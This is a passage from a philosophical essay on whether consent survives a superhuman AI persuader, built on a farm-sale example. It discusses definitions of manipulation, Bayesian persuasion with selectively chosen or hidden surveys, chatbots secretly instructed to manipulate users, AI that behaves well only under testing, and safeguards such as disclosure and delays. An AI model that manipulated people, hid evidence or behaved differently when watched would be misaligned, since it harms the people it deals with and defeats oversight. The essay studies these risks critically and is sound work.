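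The definition can apply to persuasion, because Pettit counts it as interference to misrepresent an option to someone, including by manipulating her understanding of it. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs and entering contracts. A buyer that could manipulate the owner whenever it liked would therefore dominate her even in version 1, where it only shows her the flood records.

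Giving someone good reasons is not interference, so a persuader that could use only good reasons would be different. But good reasons cannot support every answer. If the buyer could get the owner to sell for £0.8m, and could also have got her to refuse a final offer of £1.5m, at least one of those decisions would go against her reasons, unless the buyer had also changed what she wanted. So a persuader that could win any answer from her must be able to mislead her or change what she wants.

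The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a common objection, that the theory implies domination is everywhere. Students in a lecture hall could gang up and drive out the professor, but that doesn't make the professor unfree. Persuasion raises the same worry, because nearly any neighbour could lie to you. In reply to Niko Kolodny, who presses this objection, Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do to you from the possibility that such an agent might appear. Students who have no plan to act together are not yet an agent with power over the professor. The neighbour is an existing agent, but he can't mislead people at will, because they doubt him, check what he says and walk away. A superhuman persuader could mislead people at will, so the objection has less force in its case.

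Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, because they would depend on the goodwill of a superior. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives strong reason to halt research that might produce superintelligence. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Morgan Luck replies that a loss of freedom need not be bad if the right kind of agent causes it. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. Even if Luck is right, his reply offers little comfort in a bargain, where the powerful party wants to give up less.

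It is harder to show that domination makes consent invalid. The worker whose employer could fire her at will can still validly sell him her old car. Pettit is mainly asking which powers a state should restrain, and his test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. On that test, a society should not let the buyer have such power over landowners, but it does not follow that every sale to the buyer was invalid.

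### Byrnes's doubt about counsel and manipulation

The argument so far has assumed that misleading someone differs from informing her. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that a mind that understood people well enough would still draw this distinction. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was looking for a definition of manipulation that designers could build into an AI's motives.

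In one of Byrnes's examples, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because they trace the act to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this way of talking treats a person's will as if it had no causes. But Ahmed's wishes come from his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. The better someone can model all this, the more a lie and a piece of advice look like inputs with predictable results. Byrnes compares the modeller to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks be themselves.

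He adds that the words also express approval or disapproval. People who become good at changing others' desires tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation could likewise keep manipulating people while regarding it as helpful counsel.

Byrnes went through every way he could think of to draw the line and found none that solved his problem.

| Proposal | Why Byrnes rejects it |
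|---|---|
| Compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing | True information can also change what people want |
| Ask whether the AI moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection | The reflection may have no definite result, and he does not know how to train an AI to aim at it |
| Let the AI learn to protect its own power to act, then extend the idea to people | An AI with a fixed goal only has to keep it, but people are still finding out what they want |
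| Say that she is an agent if her ends are easier to predict than her means | Someone brainwashed into a new goal can still pursue it cleverly |
| Forbid the AI to aim at what she ends up wanting | To explain anything difficult, it must care what she ends up believing, and beliefs affect desires |
| Forbid unusually large effects on her goals | Good advice can have effects just as large |
| Preserve her ability to achieve a range of goals | This assumes that her choices have no outside causes |
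| Use game theory to find good incentives | Game theory usually takes people's goals as given |
| Rely on people's own sense of which influences are bad | An AI could gradually change that sense |

Max Harms, who had suggested the comparison with an AI that does nothing, replied in the comments that the comparison should cover only what a person values for its own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change only their plans, but it should not tell them harrowing stories about pigs that would change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still had no idea how to give an AI such an abstract goal. Harms's distinction separates version 1 of the farm sale, where the records change the owner's plans, from version 5, where the buyer changes what she values.

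Abram Demski suggested asking whether people would trust a way of changing their minds before going through it. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more afterwards, because they do not regard this as a legitimate way to acquire a desire. Demski admitted that "legitimate" was a convenient label and that he had no full account of it. John Wentworth was more hopeful about finding an exact definition. He argued that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and must somehow stop the processes working on those parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes replied that people do not have such separate processes, because they keep the whole plan in mind while working on one part.

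Another commenter proposed that an AI should make sure people fully understand the evidence and leave the conclusion to them. This standard would suit an adviser, but every salesman would fail it, because a salesman always cares which conclusion people reach.

The most useful proposal for bargaining was that manipulation leads to the same result whoever is listening. An AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will persuade everyone to want one, even people who hate horses, whereas honest advice leads different listeners to different conclusions. The proposal needs an amendment, because a sound mathematical proof also convinces everyone who follows it. But that result depends on the facts, since nobody could have produced a sound proof of a false statement. The amended proposal is that the result of honest persuasion varies with the listener, the facts or both.

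### Whether a predictable choice can be free

Several replies to Byrnes take the compatibilist position that a choice can be free even though it has causes. One commenter defined deception by the false beliefs it gives a person and by whose preferences she serves when she acts on those beliefs. This definition can apply even if her own preferences have causes.

Being predictable does not seem to make anyone less free. A woman who has been married for thirty years may know that her husband will turn down a job in another city, but his refusal is still his own. Someone with a perfect model of the farm's owner might predict that she would accept £1.2m and refuse £0.8m if given accurate records, and might also know which compliments would get her to accept £0.8m. Both answers are predictable and have causes, but her answer depends on the price only when she relies on the records. So a persuader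 who understood her perfectly could still respect the difference between informing her and flattering her.

Byrnes's difficulty is therefore more serious for an engineer than for a judge. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" without a formula and can hear both sides of a hard case. A designer who gives a powerful AI a vague rule has to worry that the AI will find whatever the rule doesn't cover.

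### Teachers, unused powers and weaker persuaders

A good teacher also has something like the power to win any answer. She could probably convince a class of seven-year-olds that Madrid is the capital of France, but they still learn from her that it is Paris, because she wants their beliefs to be true. The second premise therefore needs qualifying, since what the persuader wants may itself depend on the merits. A buyer's interest in a low price gives it no comparable reason to care whether the deal is good for the owner.

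A buyer might be as kind as the teacher and propose only deals that were good for the owner. Every deal she agreed to would then be good, but only because the buyer had chosen well for her, as a guardian does for a child. Relying on someone else's judgment in this way is fine for learning geography, but in the sale of a farm it leaves the decision with the buyer. The buyer's kindness, rather than the owner's consent, would then have to justify the sale.

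Another objection is that an unused power should not invalidate a choice. What a buyer would otherwise have done does not change what the owner sees or thinks, as with the two buyers who showed her the same letter. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about responsibility in 1969. In his example, a man does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else was ready to make him do it if he had decided otherwise. Frankfurt thought the man was fully responsible, since the other person played no part in what he did. For the same reason, a sale based on complete flood records should stand even if the buyer dominated the owner in Pettit's sense by being able to turn to flattery if the records failed to persuade her. The first premise must therefore be about the method the persuader used, not others it could have used.

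A persuader that could win any answer it wanted may never exist. In the exchange with Armstrong, a commenter, Han, pointed out that being a computer does not make something charismatic. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that great intelligence may not make up for a narrow channel. A superhuman chess program that could use only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player, and an AI limited to 500 words might likewise fail to persuade a mediocre human. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes the opposite view. Its author has run exercises in which people act out a future where AI outperforms humans at every remote job, and thinks most participants underestimate how persuasive such systems would be.

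Experiments can show how close current systems come to being able to win any answer, but the evidential argument does not depend on that ability. If a persuader got the owner to accept 90% of good deals and 60% of bad ones, a deal she accepted would have only a 60% chance of being good, compared with 78% for one she accepted from an ordinary buyer.

### Which agreements fail

With the first premise corrected, the argument gives a test for a single sale. The test is whether the owner would still have agreed if the buyer had used the same method to offer her a worse deal. If she would have agreed however bad the deal was, because of the buyer's influence, her agreement did not depend on the merits and the sale is invalid. The buyer's influence has to be the reason because a mother might give her farm to her son on any terms out of her own love for him, and that gift is valid.

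The sale in version 1 passes, because if the river had never flooded, the complete records would have shown it and she would have kept the farm. Version 4 fails, because the buyer could have invented the same floods for any river. Version 2 falls in between. The buyer can dwell on the wet decades even if they were rare, but only if there were some.

The result in version 3 depends on how strong the flattery was. An ordinary estate agent's charm might get an owner to accept a few per cent less than she had planned, but she would still refuse half the price. If the buyer's flattery would have worked just as well at £0.3m, she had in effect lost the ability to refuse. The test gives no clear answer in version 5, because the buyer has changed the wants the owner would use to judge whether a deal was worse.

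The father's letter is also difficult because the answer depends on how broadly we describe the buyer's method. Showing her a genuine letter could work only because her father had written one, but searching every archive for something that would move her might have worked for almost any deal. Philosophers who define knowledge as belief formed by a reliable method have similar trouble deciding how broadly to describe the method. Here the narrower description seems right for judging validity, because a letter found by search affects her exactly as the same letter found by luck would. The search still matters to anyone judging the deal from outside, because a buyer that can always find a letter will find one for bad deals too.

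## The view that safeguards can make such consent free

A surgeon knows far more medicine than her patient and could probably talk him into an operation he does not need, yet hardly anyone thinks his consent is worthless. One explanation is that safeguards protect him. A licensing body has checked her training, she owes him a duty of care, and he can ask another surgeon or change his mind on the morning of the operation. If these safeguards make his consent valid, similar ones might let a farmer validly sell her land to a buyer that could otherwise talk her into anything.

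The owner needs more protection than a surgical patient does, because most surgeons want the patient to do well, whereas the buyer keeps every pound the owner gives up. It is doubtful that she agreed freely if the same method would have got her to accept a far worse deal. A safeguard helps to the extent that it leaves her able to refuse such a deal.

### Disclosure of aims and tactics

Disclosure deals with influence that works only while hidden. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, like risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that it could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and clicking on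 the reply revealed the phrase, the tactic and its hidden aim. The other 250 saw only the conversation.

Everyone rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People who didn't see the tags moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people who did moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. That is a large effect for an interface that gave no advice on how to respond, and plain "Sponsored" labels have done much worse. But Smith and colleagues measured beliefs rather than purchases, after one sitting, and the tags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. In the conversations with tags, 40.5% of people's messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep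 talking when they would do better to leave.

The tags were accurate because the manipulating chatbot had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed the plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. So the experiment shows what honest disclosure by the manipulator can do, and a seller would need some way to make the buyer disclose its tactics.

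Even a full confession would not stop flattery that works on people who recognise it.

### Delay and limits on contact

A delay before agreement binds helps against influence that wears off. Suppose that flattery lowers the least the owner would accept, and that half of the effect fades each week once the buyer stops talking to her. For her still to accept £0.8m after *t* weeks, the buyer must at first lower her price by

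£0.2m × 2ᵗ.

With no delay, that is £0.2m. With two weeks it is £0.8m, and with three weeks it is £1.6m, which is more than the whole farm is worth to her. Real moods may fade faster or slower than this, but the longer the delay, the more a buyer relying on a passing mood has to overshoot. The delay doesn't help if the buyer can keep flattering her or if the influence is lasting. In the case of the father's letter, the owner had a month alone to think and still sold.

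She also needs to know the buyer's aims early. At the end of their experiment, Smith and colleagues told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. People who learned this only then still rated its advice more highly than those who had seen the tags during the conversation, so some of the chatbot's influence apparently survived the disclosure.

Limits on contact also address exhaustion and changes in an owner's wishes that are too gradual for her to notice. An owner who has agreed to three short meetings can't give in merely to avoid another evening of talk, and a buyer can do less to reshape her wishes in three meetings than in six months. A cap on message length also limits what a persuader can say, though experiments are needed to show how much this weakens current AI systems. Software could still try thousands of short messages on simulated owners and send the most persuasive one.

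A cap on length can even make version 2 worse, because it gives the buyer an excuse for not mentioning the embankment. A better rule would limit the buyer's conversation but let it supply as many records as it liked.

### Help on the seller's side

An independent adviser can catch mistakes that the owner has no way of seeing. In the earlier example, half of the deals on offer were good for her, and a superhuman persuader got her to accept 98% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. Suppose she cannot sell without the approval of an adviser who has never spoken to the buyer, and who approves 90% of good deals and 20% of bad ones. If his mistakes are independent of hers, the chance that a completed sale is good for her is

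(0.98 × 0.90) / (0.98 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.882 / 1.072 ≈ 82%,

compared with 51% without him. The buyer's incentives change too. Offering £0.8m now brings it an average of 0.19 × £2.2m = £0.42m, while offering £1.2m brings 0.882 × £1.8m = £1.59m. It does better to make the good offer, as an ordinary buyer would.

An AI system could also act for both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, after a pair had agreed on a deal, an AI go-between interviewed each person in confidence and drafted a revised version. The revision replaced the original only if both people accepted it, which happened in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the group without a go-between.

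The go-between kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added terms about payment, handover and guarantees, which few pairs had thought to include. People could safely confide in it because they had already agreed on a price. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this before the price is agreed, because the seller could hold out for more, but loses nothing by admitting it afterwards. The method therefore helps two people who have missed a better deal because neither dared to be frank. It would do little for the farm's owner, who might get a more convenient moving date but would still receive £0.8m.

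Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the go-between regularly found deals that left at least one person better off and neither worse off. That follows only if people would have rejected worse proposals, which the experiment did not test. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received when they were interviewed.

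A more drastic safeguard is to have an AI system bargain for the owner, so that the buyer never speaks to her. If she set a fixed minimum of £1m in advance, flattery could not lower it, but neither could good evidence. Her agent would refuse £0.8m even if the true chance of flooding were 60% and that was a good price. She would do better to let it revise the minimum in response to records from the river authority and ignore anything else the buyer tells it. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results from one that negotiated for them. Yang and Nyarko also cite evidence that people can exploit AI negotiators through persistence and specially crafted messages, and a superhuman buyer would presumably be better at this.

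The owner could instead listen to two AI systems arguing opposite sides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea with questions about stories that the human judges had not read. Two language models that could see the story argued for different answers, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

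Those questions had right answers, and the evidence for them was in the text. The owner's question about the flood risk is similar, but her question about whether she still wants to farm is not. The debaters were also evenly matched, whereas a rich buyer might afford a much better advocate than a farmer could.

### A right not to be manipulated

The law could impose safeguards so that sellers do not have to arrange their own. Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that it is time to recognise a moral right not to be manipulated. He had already argued in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) that people who care most about dignity and people who care most about welfare should both accept such a right, for different reasons.

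Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right not to be manipulated, because manipulation is hard to define. A law against it could be too vague to follow or broad enough to forbid innocent persuasion. He would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He describes some manipulation as a form of theft, which he thinks the law should forbid as it forbids theft by force or lies.

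His approach would handle the hidden £40 add-on well, but version 3 contains no hidden term, so his first prohibitions would probably not cover it. The comparison with theft suggests an answer about ownership, since a thief does not own what he steals. But we cannot use it to decide whether flattering someone into a sale is theft, because that depends on whether she consented.

### The European Union's ban

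Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation by AI. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have.
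4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm.

According to the guidelines, an AI system can break the ban without anyone intending the manipulation, by using techniques it picked up from its training data. The guidelines also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, which avoids the main weakness of defining manipulation as hidden influence. For the third condition, they draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The buyer in version 2 could therefore break the ban without stating a falsehood.

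Version 3 is harder to judge. The owner has every fact about the farm, but under the guidelines an informed decision also requires understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and she may not have understood that. If the buyer explained its methods first, two parts of the guidance would conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the guidelines as not covering emotional appeals that are transparent and come with accurate information. But an appeal can be transparent and accurate and still be impossible for her to resist. The guidelines may rest on the assumption that people can usually resist influence when it is open, which is less likely to be true when the persuader is superhuman.

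The harm condition keeps the ban from becoming too broad, but it may also allow small losses spread across many people. A loss of £0.2m on a £1m farm is probably significant, especially as it would be hard to reverse. If the buyer instead took £2,000 too much from each of a million people, it would gain £2bn, as much as from ten thousand such farms, but it might escape the ban. The guidelines treat the number of victims as relevant but still require a material and significant effect on each of them.

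The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Parliament approved amendments in June 2026 that kept the law's main provisions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, but the guidelines leave liability for the harm to other laws. Even if the authority fined the buyer, the owner might still have to go to court to recover her farm.

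### Who checks the adviser

An owner who relies on an adviser has to trust him, and she may be no better at judging advisers than at judging buyers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty about AI agents that monitor the devices in a home, since somebody must monitor the agents too. If each check needs another check, the owner still has to trust a safeguard she may be unable to judge.

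Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the buyer can talk to the adviser and persuade him as easily as it persuades the owner, so that he too approves 98% of good deals and 95% of bad ones. A completed sale then has only a 52% chance of being good for her, and the buyer again does better by offering £0.8m. Even if their errors were independent, about forty such people would all have to approve a sale to provide as much evidence that it was good for her as an ordinary seller's agreement with an ordinary buyer does. The buyer might also persuade the owner to dismiss her adviser or waive the delay. She must therefore be unable to give up the safeguards during the negotiation, either because the law requires them or because she committed herself to them beforehand.

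Defenders of safeguards reply that verifying is easier than persuading. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. Someone who can check an answer does not need to trust the person who supplied it, however persuasive that person is, so the regress stops there. The owner's adviser, for example, can detect forged figures in the buyer's flood records by comparing them with the river authority's.

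This works when there is a fact to check, the evidence is outside the buyer's control, and checking costs less than a mistake would. Someone also has to do the checking. Smith and colleagues found that only 1.1% of people's messages in the tagged conversations asked for sources or proof. An adviser who routinely checks every document is therefore more useful than a right to check that the owner will probably forget to use.

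Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because there is no false claim to check. An opposing advocate helps, since it has a reason to look for what the buyer left out. Manipulation is even harder to detect, as the classifier's poor performance shows. And if the buyer has changed what the owner wants, there is no record to check her new wish against. Wei Dai's claim that protecting people is harder than persuading them is therefore probably right about changes to what people want, but protecting them is often easier than persuading them when the facts can be checked, as with flood records.

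The owner can also partly check an adviser's loyalty by finding out who built it, who pays it and whether it earns more if she sells. Yang and Nyarko describe a dispute about digital advisers in general. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and Andrew Tuch answered that the law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties. Whoever is right, the owner should avoid an adviser that the buyer's company sells.

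She could also ask how an AI adviser had done on past sales whose results are known. A good record is some reason for trust, but less than it would be with a human. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is testing it and behaves well only during the test.

### Versions 2, 3 and 5 with safeguards

Version 2 is the easiest to repair. The buyer may still dwell on the wet decades, but an adviser or opposing advocate with the full records can explain in a few sentences what the new embankment does. If the owner then puts the risk at 50% anyway and sells for £0.8m, she has made her own judgement of the evidence, and the sale is valid.

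In version 3, the most useful safeguard is a compulsory delay of a few weeks during which the offer stays open and the buyer has no contact with the owner. This removes the pressure of the deadline and gives the effect of the flattery time to fade. At an interest rate of 5% a year, putting off a gain of £2.2m for three weeks would cost the buyer about £6,300, far less than the £200,000 that the owner stands to lose. If she still wants to sell at £0.8m after the delay, and an independent adviser has told her that this is a fifth less than her own valuation, it is hard to argue that she is selling because of the flattery.

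The same measures do much less in version 5. The owner's new wish to stop farming will probably survive a delay, and an adviser has no fact to check it against. Safeguards would have to apply from the first conversation. The buyer would have to say that it wants the farm, and there would have to be a limit on how often it could talk to her. She would also need to keep hearing from people with no stake in the sale, including some who love farming. If she still lost interest in the farm, her change of mind would be much like those people have without an AI buyer. But if the buyer first talked to her alone for six months, a delay and an adviser would come too late to protect her original wishes.

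## Whether true statements alone can manipulate

A superhuman persuader might never need to lie, because it could rely on facts and sound arguments, which seem to account for much of the persuasiveness of today's AI systems. But it would also choose which truths to tell, and that choice can decide the outcome. This is a reason to doubt that honest argument always leaves the listener free. If it did, such a persuader would raise no problem of consent, however often it got its way.

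### An honest prosecutor and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain by influencing someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is trying to do. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result.

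If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he always establishes the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and also in three out of seven cases where the defendant is innocent. The share of cases that point to guilt is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%,

and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

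"Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) defined persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumed an audience that understands how the information arose and responds to it rationally. The model therefore excludes flattery, fatigue and every other influence that bypasses reason.

### The buyer's survey

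Version 2 of the farm sale, in which the buyer slants true statements, can work in the same way. The farm is worth £1.2m to the owner if it stays dry and £0.4m if it floods, so she will sell for £0.8m only if she thinks flooding is at least 50% likely. She initially thinks it is 25% likely. The buyer commissions a survey that always reports a risk if the land will flood, and reports one a third of the time if it will not. The buyer explains to her how the survey works and shows her the result, whatever it is.

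The chance of a report of risk is

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%,

and the land will flood in half of those cases. A report of risk therefore raises her estimate to exactly 50%, and she sells. If the survey finds no risk, she knows that the land will stay dry, and she keeps a farm worth £1.2m. Her average position is

0.5 × £0.8m + 0.5 × £1.2m = £1.0m.

With full disclosure, meaning a survey that settled the matter either way, she would sell only in the 25% of cases where the land will flood:

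0.25 × £0.8m + 0.75 × £1.2m = £1.1m.

The buyer gains £2.2m whenever she sells, if the land is worth £3m to it wet or dry.

| What the buyer provides | Chance that she sells | Her average position | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 0% | £1.0m | £0 |
| The buyer's survey | 50% | £1.0m | £1.1m |
| Full disclosure | 25% | £1.1m | £0.55m |

The buyer's choice of survey makes a sale twice as likely as full disclosure would. The owner is no better off than if she had never seen a survey, and £0.1m worse off than if she had learned the truth. At a 50% chance of flooding she is indifferent between selling and keeping the farm, and the model includes the assumption that she then sells. This assumption barely affects the result. If the survey gave false alarms for 32% of dry farms, a report of risk would mean a 51% chance of flooding. She would then slightly prefer to sell, and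 the overall chance of a sale would be 49%.

### What a rational owner cannot lose

The owner reasons perfectly throughout and knows the buyer's aim and how the survey works, so the influence is neither hidden nor irrational. On Renzo's account, the buyer would not be manipulating her, because it has not impaired her response to her reasons. It might be manipulating her on Gorin's account, since the buyer chose the survey only because reading it would produce a sale. But it would be odd to call her agreement invalid when she understood everything and could have declined to read the survey.

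There is also a limit to what honest evidence can do. Before she sees any evidence, her estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might end up with. An estimate that starts at 25% can therefore reach 50% no more than half the time, however the survey is designed. For a price of £0.7m, her estimate would have to reach 62.5%, which could happen at most 40% of the time. So she can still refuse bad deals, and the worse the deal, the more often she will refuse it. A persuader restricted to honest evidence could not get whatever answer it wanted from someone who reasons perfectly and knows how the evidence was produced.

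If ten thousand owners reasoned perfectly and their estimates of 25% were right on average, openly designed surveys would persuade only about half of them to sell at £0.8m. A buyer that got all ten thousand farms at that price must have done something else, such as forging records, hiding evidence or changing what the owners wanted. An auditor could learn this by counting the sales, without reading the transcripts.

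A buyer free to raise its price would not want the survey. It could offer £1.0m, buy the farm every time and gain £2.0m, compared with an average of £1.1m from the survey. The survey is worth using only if something keeps the price down or the farm is worth less than £1.2m to the buyer. So a buyer that values farms at £3m would do best to pay perfectly rational owners what the farms are worth to those owners.

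### Surveys the owner never hears about

These protections depend on the buyer's commitment to its survey. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide this commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a method of producing messages before learning the facts, honestly tells the receiver what the method is, and then sticks to it. Without this commitment, the model becomes what economists call cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty or obligation. A buyer that could report a risk whatever the survey found would always do so. The owner would then learn nothing from the report and keep her farm.

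Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers who want to publish in the main medical journals must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. The buyer could even be allowed to withhold the result, as long as it could not fake one and the owner knew which survey it had commissioned. If it showed her nothing, she could infer that the survey had found no risk.

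What she has to know is which surveys exist. Suppose that the buyer secretly commissions three independent surveys of the same kind and shows her one that reports a risk, if there is one. She believes it is the only survey. If the land will stay dry, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%,

so she now sells 78% of the time. She thinks the chance of flooding is 50% when she does, but someone who knew about all three surveys and what the buyer had done would put it at 32% and value the farm at about £0.94m. Her average position falls to

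0.78 × £0.8m + 0.22 × £1.2m ≈ £0.89m,

which is £0.11m less than if the buyer had never approached her. The survey she saw was genuine, and the buyer described correctly how often such surveys are wrong. Her reasoning was sound as well. The loss came entirely from what she did not know about how the buyer had chosen her evidence.

An owner who suspected this could protect herself by ignoring the survey. Lin and colleagues point out that the receiver can always do this, which gives her bargaining power over the information itself. Ignoring the single, openly described survey would cost the owner nothing, because her average position is £1.0m either way, but it would cost the buyer £1.1m. She could refuse to consider any evidence short of full disclosure. A buyer that could not raise its price would do better to agree, since it would still gain £0.55m on average. But Lin and colleagues expect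 receivers to bargain like this only when they know what the sender wants and the sender cannot commit itself first. A superhuman persuader might also be good at talking her out of the demand.

The model is also much simpler than a conversation. In a LessWrong discussion of *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about persuasive AI by the economist Tadepalli, one participant expected that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A flood either happens or does not, but an owner listening to an argument about the future of farming has no such list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. She cannot work out what an ideally rational listener would conclude from the buyer's choice of this argument over a thousand others.

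### Sound arguments and suppressed evidence

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), Breakey argues that someone can wrongfully manipulate another person with sound arguments for a conclusion the manipulator sincerely believes. He imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and sets out five conditions for it.

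1. The persuader is trying to convince the listener of something.
2. She believes it is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Ana Nettel and Georges Roque argued in 2012 that persuasion by argument is not ethically worrying, because someone given reasonable arguments is persuaded only with his own acceptance and consent. Breakey broadly accepts their distinction between argument and manipulation, but replies that Bob's consent does not cover Anna's method. Bob agreed to a discussion, and he presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant. Nothing suggests that he agreed to let Anna remove part of it. Her method also fails what Breakey calls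 a "sunlight test", since it would stop working if she told Bob about it.

Breakey also objects that Anna puts her own judgement in place of Bob's, which fails to respect him as a thinker, and that any decision he bases on the resulting belief is less his own. Someone might object that Bob is responsible for his beliefs and could look the facts up. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know there is anything to look for, because people who want to persuade usually present themselves as frank and well informed.

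The sunlight test gives plausible results for the surveys. A buyer that describes its only survey passes, because the survey still works when the owner knows how the buyer designed it. A buyer that hides two of its three surveys fails. This moral result matches the arithmetic, since the owner's average position falls below £1.0m when the buyer hides those surveys.

Version 2 is less clear. Breakey does not object to a persuader who spends most of her time on the points she thinks most important, but he counts evidence as suppressed if she puts it in the small print, or mentions it offhand, in order to hide it. Mentioning the new embankment in passing would therefore be suppression if the buyer did so to hide it. But the second condition requires the buyer to believe that selling is good for the owner, and the buyer may not believe this. Failing that condition hardly helps the buyer, since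 Breakey does not claim that conduct is acceptable merely because it falls outside his definition, and an insincere persuader seems worse than Anna.

The buyer has a better defence under the fifth condition. Breakey exempts negotiators and salespeople when their role is obvious, because everyone expects them to argue for their own side. A listener who knows he is not getting the full story can decide whether to keep listening and look for information elsewhere. The exemption does not apply when the role is unclear, as when a friend who sells cars advises you which car to buy. An AI buyer that introduces itself as a helpful guide to flood risk would lose the exemption for the same reason.

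Even when the buyer's role makes it obvious that it selects evidence, the owner can correct for the selection only if she also knows how hard it searched. After one report of risk, her estimate should be 50% if the buyer commissioned a single survey, 32% if it picked the report from three surveys, and barely more than her original 25% if it picked from ten. People have some sense of how much trouble a human salesman will take to find helpful facts, but much less sense of what software might search through before presenting evidence. Breakey's exemption should therefore be narrower for a superhuman persuader.

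### Whether the buyer had to volunteer anything

The buyer could reply that bargainers have no duty to volunteer facts. Strudler (2009), in *The Moral Problem in Insider Trading*, gives two examples that support this. In the first, someone buying land for a new Disney theme park needs one last plot, which belongs to a savvy used-car salesman. Strudler thinks this buyer must not lie about the plan but need not reveal it, since an owner who knew of it could hold out for an unfairly high price. In the second, an engineer named Edna studies engines for years and discovers a flaw that will ruin Toyota. She bets against the company's shares without telling anyone why, and Strudler sees nothing wrong with it. A duty to tell would also discourage research, because Edna would earn little from her work if she had to share the result before trading on it.

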